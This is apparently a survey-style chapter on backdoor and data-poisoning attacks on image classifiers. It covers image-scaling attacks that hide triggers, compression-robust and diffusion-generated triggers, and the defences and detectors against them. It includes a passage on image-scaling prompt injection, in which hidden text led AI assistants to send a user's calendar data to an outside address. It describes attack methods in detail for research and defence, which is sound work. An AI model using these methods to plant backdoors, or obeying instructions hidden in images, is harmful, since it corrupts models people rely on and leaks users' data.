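In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used an image-scaling attack to hide the trigger of a BadNets attack. The source image S was a clean photograph, and the target image T was a small version of it with a black square in the lower left corner.

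Hiding the square can help both kinds of attacker described earlier. An attacker who trained the model can hide it in the images submitted later, in case somebody examines them. An attacker who only supplies data can hide it in the poisoned training images. Once the model is trained, it responds to a visible square, such as one stuck on a real road sign, so this attacker no longer needs a scaling attack.

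Quiring and Rieck enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256×256 pixels, then shrank them back to 32×32 with TensorFlow's bilinear scaling. They chose this ratio of eight to resemble the ratio between the size of typical ImageNet photographs and the input size of the networks that classify them. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over ten target classes, was almost perfect. Hiding the square trigger in the test images did not lower the rate, nor did hiding it in the training images as well.

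This outcome follows almost directly from the optimisation problem. Quiring and Rieck set ε to 1, so every pixel the network received was within one brightness level of the openly triggered version. A network that responds to the visible square will almost certainly respond to such a close copy. The harder task was making the altered photographs look innocent, and the attack did this less completely. The black square contrasts strongly with its surroundings, so it left an unusual patch of noise in the large image. Quiring and Rieck consider the patch hard to notice in a quick check but do not claim it is invisible.

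They were more successful at hiding a different kind of poison, a faint copy of another image blended over the whole picture at α = 0.3. The change was spread over so many pixels that it became noise they could not see even on closer inspection.

The label is still wrong even when the trigger is hidden. An inspector who compares pictures with labels could reject a stop sign labelled "speed limit" without seeing the trigger.

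*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) provides some later evidence from real photographs. Quiring and colleagues briefly retrained VGG-19 on 2,000 clean ImageNet images and 350 images with a hidden trigger. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 75.7%. They counted an attack as successful if the target class was among the model's top five answers, which is easier to achieve than making it the first answer.

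### One pixel too many

A hidden trigger depends on the resizer reading exactly the pixels that the attacker changed. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) measured what happens when the resizer reads different pixels. Lohn resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 2000×2000 pixels and hid a complete second picture in each. He designed the hidden pictures to appear at 299×299 pixels, the input size of Inception V3, and tested the photographs on that network and on VGG16, which takes 224×224 pixels. The table shows how often each network's top prediction matched the visible or the hidden picture.

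| Network and resizing | Visible picture | Hidden picture |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, default | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| VGG16, default | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Inception V3, antialiasing | 82.1% | 0.3% |
| VGG16, antialiasing | 67.7% | 0.1% |

At the intended size, Inception recognised the hidden pictures about as well as ordinary photographs. At the other size, the attack never produced the intended answer, though stray pixels from the hidden picture cut VGG16's accuracy on the visible picture from 71.3% to 34.3%. These tests hid whole pictures and used models without a backdoor, so the results show how precisely the size must match but don't give an attack success rate for a trigger.

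A small trigger may tolerate slightly more error in the output size. When Lohn shrank one altered photograph to a size one pixel larger or smaller than intended, traces of the hidden picture remained only in the corners. The photograph measured 3744×6660 pixels. If a program shrinks it to 300 pixels per side instead of 299, the positions it reads in the source shift gradually with distance from the corner. The shift is less than one source pixel for the first 13 new pixels along the longer side and the first 24 along the shorter. Part of a trigger in the corner could therefore survive a mismatch that destroys everything in the middle.

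The usual ImageNet recipe resizes images to 256 pixels and then crops them to 224, so an attacker who knew only the network's 224-pixel input size would prepare the trigger for the wrong size.

Whether a hidden trigger appears depends on the resizing method as well as the size. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, hid a picture in a photograph so that nearest-neighbour scaling would reveal it. When they shrank the photograph with Lanczos instead, which combines more pixels, the result looked like the original. In all the combinations they tried, the hidden picture appeared only with the method they had prepared for. However, different methods can use the same pixels at certain whole-number ratios, so a hidden picture can also appear with other methods. Quiring and Rieck report that other methods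 gave identical results at their ratio of eight.

Re-encoding is another obstacle because the altered pixels are fine detail. In the 2023 tests by Quiring and colleagues, 84.6% of hidden whole pictures remained effective after JPEG compression at quality 90, but only 24.3% did at quality 50. The ASR of hidden triggers fell less, from 77.0% at quality 90 to 74.0% at quality 50, but the researchers planted a new backdoor at each quality setting, using images compressed in the same way. The network could learn whatever remained of the square, so the test doesn't show that a backdoor trained on intact squares would respond to compressed ones.

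### One photograph for several sizes

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on a single size. Their attack, OmClic, puts several hidden pictures into one photograph, each of which appears at a different output size. They replace the strict limit on errors with a sum:

loss = ‖Δ‖ + ‖scale₁(S + Δ) − T₁‖ + … + ‖scaleₖ(S + Δ) − Tₖ‖

Each of the k terms after ‖Δ‖ measures the difference between the photograph shrunk to one of the sizes and the picture hidden for that size. The attack can leave some error in every hidden picture, and this error matters little if nobody looks at the shrunken images.

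The OmClic paper describes its attack as the first of this kind, although Lohn had already made a photograph of a sloth that became a shark when resized to 299 pixels and a boat at 224. Lohn copied the pixels of both pictures into place, so a few from the boat overwrote the shark. OmClic automatically balances the conflicting requirements of the different sizes.

Hiding the poisoned images this way also hides their wrong labels. In the face-recognition test, the large photographs show the target person and are labelled with that person's name. The pictures hidden in them, which appear after resizing, show other people with a blue square in the corner. An inspector therefore sees correct labels, as in a clean-label attack, but the network trains on the same mislabelled images as in an ordinary backdoor attack.

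Wang and colleagues altered 448×448-pixel photographs so that a trigger would appear when they were resized to 96, 112 or 224 pixels, and trained ResNet-18 on data containing 59 of them. On photographs of 60 well-known people, the attack success rate was 100% at all three sizes, the same as with visible triggers, and clean accuracy barely changed. The attack also worked when they trained VGG16 with the same altered photographs. With 30 altered photographs among 4,921 training images, the attack success rate at 224 pixels was 95.4%.

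Thirty images make up 0.61% of the dataset, but that number is a third of the target person's 90 photographs. According to the paper's introduction, six altered images are enough for the face recogniser, but the smallest number in its detailed experiments is 20.

The main drawback is visible damage to the image. The next table shows the typical change per pixel, in brightness levels, calculated from the reported image quality for photographs of faces with pictures hidden at 64, 96 and 114 pixels.

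| Hidden pictures | 448-pixel photograph | 1024-pixel photograph |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 | 5 |
| Two | 20 | 9 |
| Three | 27 | 12 |

The photographs in the backdoor tests probably looked worse than those in the quality measurements. Each had to contain a picture 224 pixels wide, half the photograph's own width. With nearest-neighbour scaling, that picture alone fixes a quarter of the photograph's pixels, whereas the three hidden pictures in the quality measurements together fixed at most 13%. Wang and colleagues give no quality figures for the larger set of sizes, so the perfect ASR and the claim that the changes are almost imperceptible don't come from the same images.

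### Averaging and repairing the pixels

Area scaling gives every source pixel equal weight, as the averaging method did in the eight-pixel example, which removes the cause of the problem. Antialiasing has a similar effect. In Lohn's tests, it reduced recognition of the hidden pictures to chance, but it also lowered Inception's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 86.9% to 85.0% and could make resizing far slower for large images. Lohn attributes the lost accuracy to blur. If blur is the cause, training the network on images resized in the same way might recover some of the accuracy.

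Averaging dilutes a hidden trigger without removing it, and *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also notes this drawback. How much of the trigger remains depends on how much the image shrinks. If the attacker blackens one pixel in every 8×8 block, averaging each block leaves the equivalent of a black square at 1/64 opacity, which darkens a mid-grey background by about two brightness levels. If the image shrinks only to half its width, the attacker controls one pixel in four and the square keeps an opacity of 1/4.

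A square that faint should have little effect on a model trained on solid ones. But Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on faint squares can also respond to solid ones. If the poisoned training images are shrunk by averaging, the network might still learn the diluted square, and the attacker could later activate the backdoor with a solid one. The risk would be greatest for images only slightly larger than the network's input.

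Another defence repairs the image before shrinking it. The defender knows which pixels the resizer will read, and replaces each with a value calculated from its neighbours, such as their median. In the eight-pixel row, the altered pixel's neighbours are all 100, so the repair returns it to 100. To defeat this repair, the attacker would have to change the neighbours as well, which would make the alteration visible. Quiring and colleagues say the repair prevents every variant of the attack and largely preserves the photograph. Kim and colleagues object that it inevitably reduces the quality of the network's input.

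Wang and colleagues propose a simpler defense against their own attack, which shrinks the image to a random intermediate size and then to the final one. The first resize reads different pixels from those the attacker prepared. They advise against intermediate sizes that are multiples of the final one, because these can leave traces of the hidden picture. They illustrate the method with example images but report no ASR.

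### Finding the altered images

Prevention stops the attack but doesn't reveal that anyone tampered with the data, so a company deciding whether to trust a supplier needs detection. The altered pixels lie on a regular grid, which produces peaks at particular spatial frequencies. Defenders know the image's size before and after shrinking, so they can calculate where those peaks should be.

In their 2023 study, Quiring and colleagues tested detectors on equal numbers of altered and ordinary ImageNet photographs, with each detector set to raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary images. The table shows the share of altered images each detector found, calculated from its reported accuracy and false alarms. The trigger was a black square of 225 pixels in an image that shrank to 224×224. The rescaling method, which comes from *Decamouflage*, shrinks the image, enlarges it again and measures how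 much it has changed.

| Detector | Whole picture hidden | Small trigger hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the expected peaks | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| Position of the peaks | 100% | 63.1% |
| Comparing repaired patches | 94.0% | 53.7% |
| Rescaling | 97.6% | 0.2% |

The study's summary gives more favourable figures, with a detection rate of 90% for the frequency method and at least three out of four attacks found by comparing patches. But these figures are the share of all images that the detectors classified correctly. Half of the images were harmless, so a detector that flags nothing would score 50%.

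Kim and colleagues had reported 99.9% accuracy for *Decamouflage*, but for images that hid a whole picture. A small trigger leaves nearly all of the image unchanged, so comparisons of the complete image miss it. Quiring and Rieck had found the same weakness in two earlier detectors. Combining the peak-strength and patch detectors raised the detection rate for hidden triggers to 86.0%, with false alarms on 2.0% of ordinary images. A rainbow-patterned trigger was harder to find than the black square because its mixed colours produced weaker peaks.

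An attacker who knows about the frequency detector can weaken the peaks. When Quiring and colleagues reduced them to a fifth of their strength, the peak-strength detector's accuracy on small triggers fell from 87.1% to 48.5%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 77%. Weakening the peaks also changed the photographs more, by roughly five brightness levels per pixel instead of two. Re-encoding the images as JPEG at quality 50 had a milder effect, lowering the detector's accuracy to 70.9%.

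Repairing pixels and comparing the results is harder to evade, for the same reason that the repair works as a defence. To detect small triggers, though, the method has to compare the image patch by patch. An attacker might spread a trigger over several patches so that none of them stands out. The study raises this possibility but does not test it.

### Library defaults and deployed systems

A developer's exposure depends partly on resizing settings that few people choose deliberately. Xiao and colleagues found in 2019 that nearly all the default resizing methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks were vulnerable. In October 2020, Lohn listed TensorFlow and OpenCV as vulnerable by default, while scikit-image had antialiasing switched on and Pillow was harder to attack. PyTorch's image tools used Pillow, but developers could replace them with a faster version based on OpenCV. The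 2023 detection study treated bilinear scaling as vulnerable in OpenCV and TensorFlow, but included only nearest-neighbour scaling from Pillow. Later releases may have changed these defaults.

In the original paper, Xiao and colleagues fooled running image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent without knowing how the services resized images. Baidu's service classified a picture of a sheep as a grey wolf with 94% confidence. A year later, TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted Rieck as saying that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

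The most recent demonstrations target AI assistants. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that reveal written instructions when a system shrinks them. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, among others. In one case, an assistant configured to use other tools without asking followed the hidden text and sent a user's calendar data to an outside email address. These attacks involved no backdoor, because the models were following text they could read, but they show that vulnerable resizing was still in use in August 2025 and that libraries still differed in how they applied antialiasing.

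Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them and, if they must shrink them, to show users the image the model receives. Viewing the resized images would also help anyone who checks training data, because OmClic relies on the inspector looking at the photographs before resizing. An inspector who first resized them with the software and output size used for training would see a stranger with a blue square, labeled as the target person.

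## Poisoned datasets that are compressed or regenerated before training

People usually store, upload and download a poisoned dataset before the victim trains a model on it, and they usually compress large image collections to do so. If this compression erases the trigger, the model does not learn the backdoor.

In their 2026 study of lossy compression, Li and colleagues passed clean and poisoned images through the same codec before training. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, with every image resized to 64×64 pixels. The codecs were JPEG, JPEG 2000, BPG and three learned codecs, which use one neural network to turn an image into a compact set of numbers and another to rebuild the image from them. ELIC, one of the learned codecs, stored GTSRB's traffic-sign images at about 1.6 bits per pixel, a fifteenth of their uncompressed size, compared with about 1.9 for JPEG.

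The tests covered three attacks that work well without compression. FTrojan alters an image's frequency coefficients, which spreads faint changes over the pixels. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the image. WaNet warps the image slightly.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 after compression with the learned codec Mbt-2018. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the WaNet models. Networks trained on clean data had a clean accuracy of about 93%.

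| Network | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet | Clean accuracy, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.53% | 44.17% | 77.58% | 84.72% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.05% | 16.17% | 51.25% | 86.30% |
| SENet | 11.13% | 16.14% | 28.05% | 89.23% |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.71% | 13.07% | 16.74% | 90.35% |

FTrojan's ASR is close to 10% on every network, the level expected from an ineffective trigger, because its pattern consists of fine detail that codecs discard. WaNet's trigger can survive compression because it moves parts of the picture instead of adding texture, and a codec has to keep edges roughly in place. But its ASR ranges from 77.58% on ResNet-18 to 16.74% on MobileNetV2, although both networks trained on images from the same codec, so whether a trigger survives also depends on the network.

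The choice of codec mattered much less. Across all six codecs, WaNet's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed between 73% and 78% with ResNet-18, and between 14% and 17% with MobileNetV2.

The clean accuracies in the last column may help explain why the networks differ. Networks with a higher ASR under WaNet have lower clean accuracy, and BppAttack's results follow the same order. After compression, a warped image looks much like an ordinary one. A network that learns to respond to the small remaining difference may also misclassify some clean images as triggered, while a network that ignores the difference treats the relabelled images as errors. This explanation is tentative because the traffic-sign results don't follow the same order.

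The share of poisoned images also differed, at 5% for FTrojan, 10% for WaNet and 20% for BppAttack. WaNet did better than BppAttack with half as many poisoned images, but it had twice as many as FTrojan, which could explain some of its lead over FTrojan.

With ResNet-18, FTrojan's ASR was similar on GTSRB (30.61%) and CelebA (31.16%), but the two figures have different meanings. In a control run on GTSRB, the model assigned fewer than 1% of images without a trigger to the target class, so the trigger clearly kept some effect there. The CelebA figure is close to the rate that Duan and colleagues measured for a backdoor that did not respond, so FTrojan probably had almost no effect on that dataset.

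### Clean-label attacks and a known codec

Li and colleagues also tested two clean-label attacks on the traffic signs. Narcissus adds a faint pattern computed with a substitute network. Sleeper Agent adds computed noise to the training images and uses a different, visible trigger after training. After compression, the ASR was 17.27% for Narcissus and 10.04% for Sleeper Agent.

These figures have no uncompressed baseline. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out even without compression, so we can't tell from the low rates how much of the failure the codec caused.

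Another experiment shows more directly that the codec matters. The researchers computed a new Narcissus pattern with a learned codec, Cheng-2020, placed between the triggered image and the substitute network, so the search favoured patterns that still work after compression. The new pattern raised the ASR under Cheng-2020 from 23.54% to 67.53%, but its ASR under ELIC was only 11.07%.

Xue and colleagues had prepared for compression by changing how the model trains, which an attacker can do only by controlling training. An attacker who adapts the pattern instead needs to control only the data, but has to know which codec other people will use. Results from one pair of codecs can't show how often such patterns transfer between codecs.

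### Giving the trigger more bits

Both of the study's main remedies use region-of-interest coding, a feature many codecs already have. The encoder receives a map of how many bits to use for each part of the picture. For instance, it could keep a suspected tumour sharp and compress the rest of a medical scan more heavily. Any ordinary decoder can open the resulting file.

The first remedy preserves an existing trigger by using a map that gives more bits to the finely detailed parts of a poisoned image, where an invisible trigger is likely to be. If only poisoned images received such maps, the maps could help identify them, so Li and colleagues also compressed each clean image with a map taken from a randomly chosen poisoned one.

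The next table compares ordinary compression with this remedy. All results are for ResNet-18.

| Attack and dataset | Ordinary compression | Trigger preserved |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, CIFAR-10 | 12.53% | 94.91% |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-10 | 44.17% | 96.23% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 77.58% | 98.43% |
| FTrojan, GTSRB | 30.61% | 89.34% |
| BppAttack, GTSRB | 42.25% | 87.23% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 72.32% | 93.85% |
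| Sleeper Agent, GTSRB | 10.04% | 45.24% |
| Narcissus, GTSRB | 17.27% | 50.26% |

On CelebA, the remedy reduced clean accuracy to about 72%, compared with 76.90% for a clean model.

It also made the files larger. Traffic signs with a preserved FTrojan trigger averaged 1.036 KiB under ELIC, 31% more than the 0.789 KiB under ordinary compression. Some of the improvement could therefore come from compressing the images less. A fair comparison would use ordinary compression at the larger file size, but the study doesn't include one.

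### Removing the original trigger

If the first remedy only preserved existing triggers, it should have no effect on images without one. Li and colleagues tested this on the traffic sign images by removing the trigger and keeping the special compression.

| Poisoned images have | FTrojan | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and special compression | 83.77% | 93.85% | 85.02% |
| Special compression only | 42.13% | 40.76% | 48.00% |
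| Neither | 0.43% | 0.89% | 0.89% |

They conclude that the original trigger remains essential and that the remedy mainly preserves it. The large drop from the first row to the second supports the first claim. But special compression alone raised the ASR from below 1% to more than 40%, so the way the encoder distributes bits partly acts as a trigger.

The first row seems to mix results from two networks. The figures for FTrojan and BppAttack match those for the pre-activation ResNet-18 elsewhere in the paper, while the WaNet figure matches the ordinary ResNet-18. This makes the attacks hard to compare, but it is unlikely to explain a 40-point jump in every attack.

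The borrowed maps may be the cause. A poisoned image's map is computed from its own detail, so the extra bits go to its edges and textures, whereas a clean image's map is computed from another picture, so the extra bits may go to an empty patch of sky. Poisoned images would then keep their detail better than clean ones, with or without the trigger, and a network could learn that difference. Giving each clean image a map computed from its own detail would test this explanation.

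### Uneven sharpness as the trigger

The second remedy replaces the added pattern with uneven compression. The encoder compresses clean images evenly but gives every poisoned image the same quality map, such as a checkerboard of higher and lower quality. After decoding, some squares have slightly more fine detail than others, and the network learns to link this arrangement to the target class.

In the main experiments, the checkerboard has eight squares, each eight pixels wide, along each side of the image. A coarser version divides the image into quarters. Based on the reported image quality, the poisoned images differ from the originals by about 3.4 brightness levels per pixel.

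With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate under the Mbt-2018 codec was between 99.46% and 100% for all four networks and all three datasets. The lowest rate under any codec was 97.23%, for JPEG on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a model trained without poisoned images. Poisoning 2% of CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 98.91%.

This attack is more similar to earlier compression-based attacks than Li and colleagues' comparison suggests. Like them, it uses a compression trace as the trigger and depends on the encoder treating poisoned images differently from clean ones. The earlier attacks mostly failed when all images went through the same codec. In the new attack, all images also go through the same codec, but not with the same settings.

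The clue no longer depends on clean images being uncompressed, because an even loss of detail in all of them doesn't resemble a checkerboard of sharper and softer squares.

The researchers also replaced half or all of the clean training images with uncompressed ones, as might happen if the victim added photographs from another source. On the traffic signs, the second attack's ASR stayed at 100%, and the preserved FTrojan trigger's ASR stayed between 88% and 91%. The test with half the clean images replaced is more informative, because when every clean image is uncompressed, ordinary compression traces alone can distinguish the poisoned images, which makes the attacker's task easier.

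### A second compression

A website that re-encodes uploads would compress the attacker's files again, without the special map. The table shows the attack success rate on traffic signs after one more JPEG compression at each of three quality settings.

| Trigger | No second pass | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, preserved by the first remedy | 89.34% | 10.83% | 17.87% | 25.56% |
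| Uneven sharpness, 8×8 squares | 100% | 73.27% | 88.87% | 96.57% |
| Uneven sharpness, 2×2 squares | 100% | 79.59% | 95.65% | 97.08% |

The first remedy protects a trigger through only one encoding. FTrojan's pattern still consists of fine detail, which the next encoder may discard.

Uneven sharpness survives a second compression better. The compression removes detail mainly from the sharper squares, because the softer ones have little left. This reduces the contrast between them, but the contrast disappears only if the compression is strong enough to make them equally soft. Concentric squares did slightly better than either checkerboard, with an ASR of 96.37% at quality 75. Choosing one of the three patterns at random for each poisoned image lowered the ASR to 85.32%, probably because the network had fewer examples of each.

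Re-encoding at quality 50 lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and most triggered images still activated the backdoor. At quality 90, both clean accuracy and the attack's success rate were almost unchanged for the 8×8 pattern.

These losses of accuracy suggest that only the test images were compressed a second time. When Li and colleagues used JPEG for both training and test images in another experiment, a clean ResNet-18 still classified 98.32% of the traffic signs correctly. The model backdoored with the 8×8 pattern fell to 92.84% accuracy when they recompressed images at quality 75, which looks like the effect of a mismatch between training and use. If so, the figures apply to a website that re-encodes pictures sent to a finished model. They don't show whether the backdoor would form if somebody re-encoded the whole dataset before training.

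In a more direct test of that situation, the researchers blurred all the traffic-sign training images, clean and poisoned, before training. With a 3×3 blur, the ASR was 100% for the coarse checkerboard and 93.87% for the fine one. With a 7×7 blur, the rates were 96.21% and 80.73%. The paper doesn't report how much these blurs reduced clean accuracy.

Flipping could be a greater problem for the attacker. Mirroring a checkerboard with an even number of columns swaps its sharp and soft squares, so a network trained on one arrangement would receive the opposite one. If the victim randomly flips images during training, the network should learn both. Concentric squares look the same after a flip. Shrinking the image by averaging pixels would also remove some of the fine detail that distinguishes sharp squares from soft ones. Li and colleagues don't report testing flipping, cropping or resizing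 after compression.

### Detecting the pattern

The changes are hard to see, but a simple program can detect some of them. Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on the strength of each spatial frequency in an image. They measured the detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of poisoned images it correctly flags and the share of clean images it correctly leaves unflagged. Random guessing would score 50%.

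| Training attack | Test attack | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 squares | 8×8 squares | 71.0% |
| 2×2 squares | 2×2 squares | 86.9% |
| Preserved FTrojan | Preserved FTrojan | 58.7% |
| 8×8 squares | 2×2 squares | 60.5% |
| 8×8 squares | Preserved FTrojan | 52.5% |

The coarse checkerboard survives a second compression better but is easier to detect. Detection worked much worse when the defender had trained on a different pattern. A defender who suspects this kind of attack could make training examples of many patterns by compressing ordinary photographs with different maps, but a balanced accuracy of 71% would still mean many false alarms in a large dataset.

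A better detector is probably possible. This one measures how strong each frequency is across the whole image, so it discards the location of the detail, which is what makes up the trigger. Measuring the sharpness of each square separately would keep that information. The poisoned images all share the same arrangement of detail, so averaging these measurements over every image labelled as the target class might reveal the arrangement even if it is faint in each image. A defender could also examine the compressed files, where the encoder's uneven use of bits may be easier to detect than in the decoded pixels.

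The purification methods ZIP and SampDetox, which had suppressed a two-pixel patch, had only a limited effect on uneven sharpness. The researchers suggest that these methods are designed to find added noise, which this attack doesn't introduce. Training the finished model further with a method called FST was more promising.

### Control of the encoder

Both remedies assume that the attacker compresses the dataset and that everyone else uses the files unchanged. This is realistic when the attacker publishes a ready-made dataset for download. It is less realistic when the attacker posts photographs on a website for others to collect, because the website may re-encode them first.

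The first remedy normally requires even more control because the attacker also compresses the clean images with borrowed maps. The test with uncompressed clean images suggests that the attack can work without this step, but the extra difference in compression between clean and poisoned images may have helped it.

For the second attack, the attacker needs the encoder again when the model is in use. The trigger is a particular arrangement of sharp and soft squares in the photograph, so the attacker has to send a prepared file and can't just hold an object in front of somebody else's camera.

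### Training images redrawn by a generator

Developers who have too few photographs can use an image generator to make more. This technique, called generative data augmentation, usually adds noise to a real photograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which produces a new picture of the same kind of object. The developer then trains a model on both the original and generated images. If the original contains a trigger, the generated image may or may not contain it too.

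Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, give two reasons why a fine pattern tends to disappear. First, popular generators such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the image. A neural encoder compresses it, much as a learned codec does, and loses high-frequency detail. Second, the generator then removes noise step by step, and it tends to remove a faint, fine pattern as if it were noise.

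Lu and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes an image generator that adds the trigger to its own pictures. The attacker trains the generator on correctly labeled images, with the trigger on every image in the target class. A developer later asks it for ordinary pictures of each class and trains a classifier on them. When Lu and colleagues simply continued training Stable Diffusion on images poisoned with COMBAT, a clean-label attack that computes faint noise for each image, a classifier trained on the generator's pictures had an attack success rate of only 2.5%.

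Training a smaller generator from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 images gave very different results, with ASRs from about 60% to nearly 100% for five triggers. That generator had not been trained on clean pictures of the target class, so it learned the trigger as part of what such pictures look like. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training, though, because this was also a different kind of generator. To make Stable Diffusion keep the trigger, Lu and colleagues designed a pattern that is the same in every image and still works when blurred. They report that this and changes to the training objective greatly improved the result.

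*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses redrawing as a defence. It repeatedly adds noise to each training image and removes it with a diffusion model, then checks whether this changes the prediction of a model trained on the poisoned data. If it does, the image probably contained a trigger, so the method replaces it with a redrawn version and tries to restore its correct label. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 1.51%, and clean accuracy was 93.35%.

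The method also selects images and corrects labels, so redrawing alone does not account for all of the protection. In one test, its rule for choosing among redrawn versions lowered the ASR by 97.71 percentage points compared with a simpler rule. The defence also needs a diffusion model that has not learned the same trigger. When Zhou and colleagues used one trained on images with the BadNets patch, the ASR was 99.76% for BadNets and below 2% for four other attacks. Like the generator trained from scratch, this model had learned the patch as a normal part of the picture.

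*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a related defence that rebuilds each training image from a limited set of learned components. Small added disturbances have no exact match in the set, so the rebuilt image should lose them.

### Clean-label triggers on generated images

Generated images can weaken an attack even when the generator never processes the trigger. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a method based on Stable Diffusion to make four variants of each training photograph. They then added older clean-label triggers to some of the finished variants, so the generator could not erase them.

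COMBAT's average attack success rate over six small datasets fell from 22.70% on original photographs to 7.86% on generated images. About a fifth of the target class was poisoned in both cases, but the generated images made that class five times as large, so the success rate fell even though there were several times as many poisoned images.

The average hides large differences. The last column shows InvLBA, the attack that Xiang and colleagues designed for generated images.

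| Dataset | COMBAT, original images | COMBAT, generated images | InvLBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 10.77% | 8.77% | 98.27% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, reduced | 40.89% | 14.89% | 72.44% |
| CelebA, reduced | 44.77% | 17.31% | 97.56% |
| Caltech-101 | 0.31% | 0.89% | 53.15% |
| Cars | 21.36% | 0.88% | 39.91% |
| Pets | 18.08% | 4.40% | 69.12% |

Even with original photographs, COMBAT hardly worked on two of the six datasets. Most of the other older attacks also hardly worked on original photographs, and four of them had an average ASR of about 6% or less. Narcissus's average ASR fell from 25.31% on original images to 18.35% on generated ones, but on CelebA it rose slightly, from 73.20% to 75.20%. The conditions were hard for any clean-label attack because these datasets contain at most about a hundred photographs per class and the triggers had to be invisible.

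Xiang and colleagues explain the loss with a quantity they call adversarial perturbation sensitivity:

M = average of f_c(x + P(x)) over images x of the target class c

Here P(x) is the change that the trigger makes to the image, and f_c is a clean model's confidence that the resulting image belongs to class c. A low M helps the attacker, because the network is more likely to rely on a trigger that makes the object harder to recognise. The paper shows that an upper limit on the attack's error rises with M.

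On the ImageNet subset, M rose from 0.33 for original images to 0.45 for generated ones, which fits the explanation. On Pets, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT lost about three quarters of its ASR. InvLBA's M on the ImageNet subset was 0.38, worse than the value for older triggers on original photographs, but its ASR was far higher than COMBAT's there. A higher upper limit also doesn't mean the actual error is higher. M may be part of the explanation, but these values don't predict the results well.

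### A trigger added during generation

InvLBA adds its trigger while Stable Diffusion is generating the image, by altering the compressed version that the model works on. It makes one fixed change partway through noise removal, when the main shapes are in place, and the remaining steps turn the result into a natural-looking picture. The attacker computes the change in advance so that a substitute network assigns the finished pictures to the target class.

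A trigger introduced this way doesn't have to survive the neural encoder, because the attacker adds it after encoding. The later steps can make the trigger less visible, but they also render it as part of the image rather than as noise on top.

The average ASR was 71.74%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low ASR on Cars to its 196 classes. When the victim used a different kind of network from the attacker's substitute, the ASR on three datasets ranged from 50.00% to 98.19%. Twenty people tried to pick out the one poisoned picture in groups of five and were wrong about 80% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

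The attacker must control the generation step, for example by supplying augmented datasets. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker presumably has to run the chosen photograph through the generator with the same change, which produces a redrawn picture instead of the original file.

Xiang and colleagues also tested the attack against the *DataElixir* defence, which redraws suspicious training images. The ASR fell from 98.27% to 78.28% on CIFAR-10, from 72.44% to 51.20% on the ImageNet subset and from 97.56% to 81.50% on CelebA. The defence had reduced the ASR of older attacks to a few per cent. One probable reason is that a diffusion model drew this trigger, so another diffusion model is less likely to treat it as noise.
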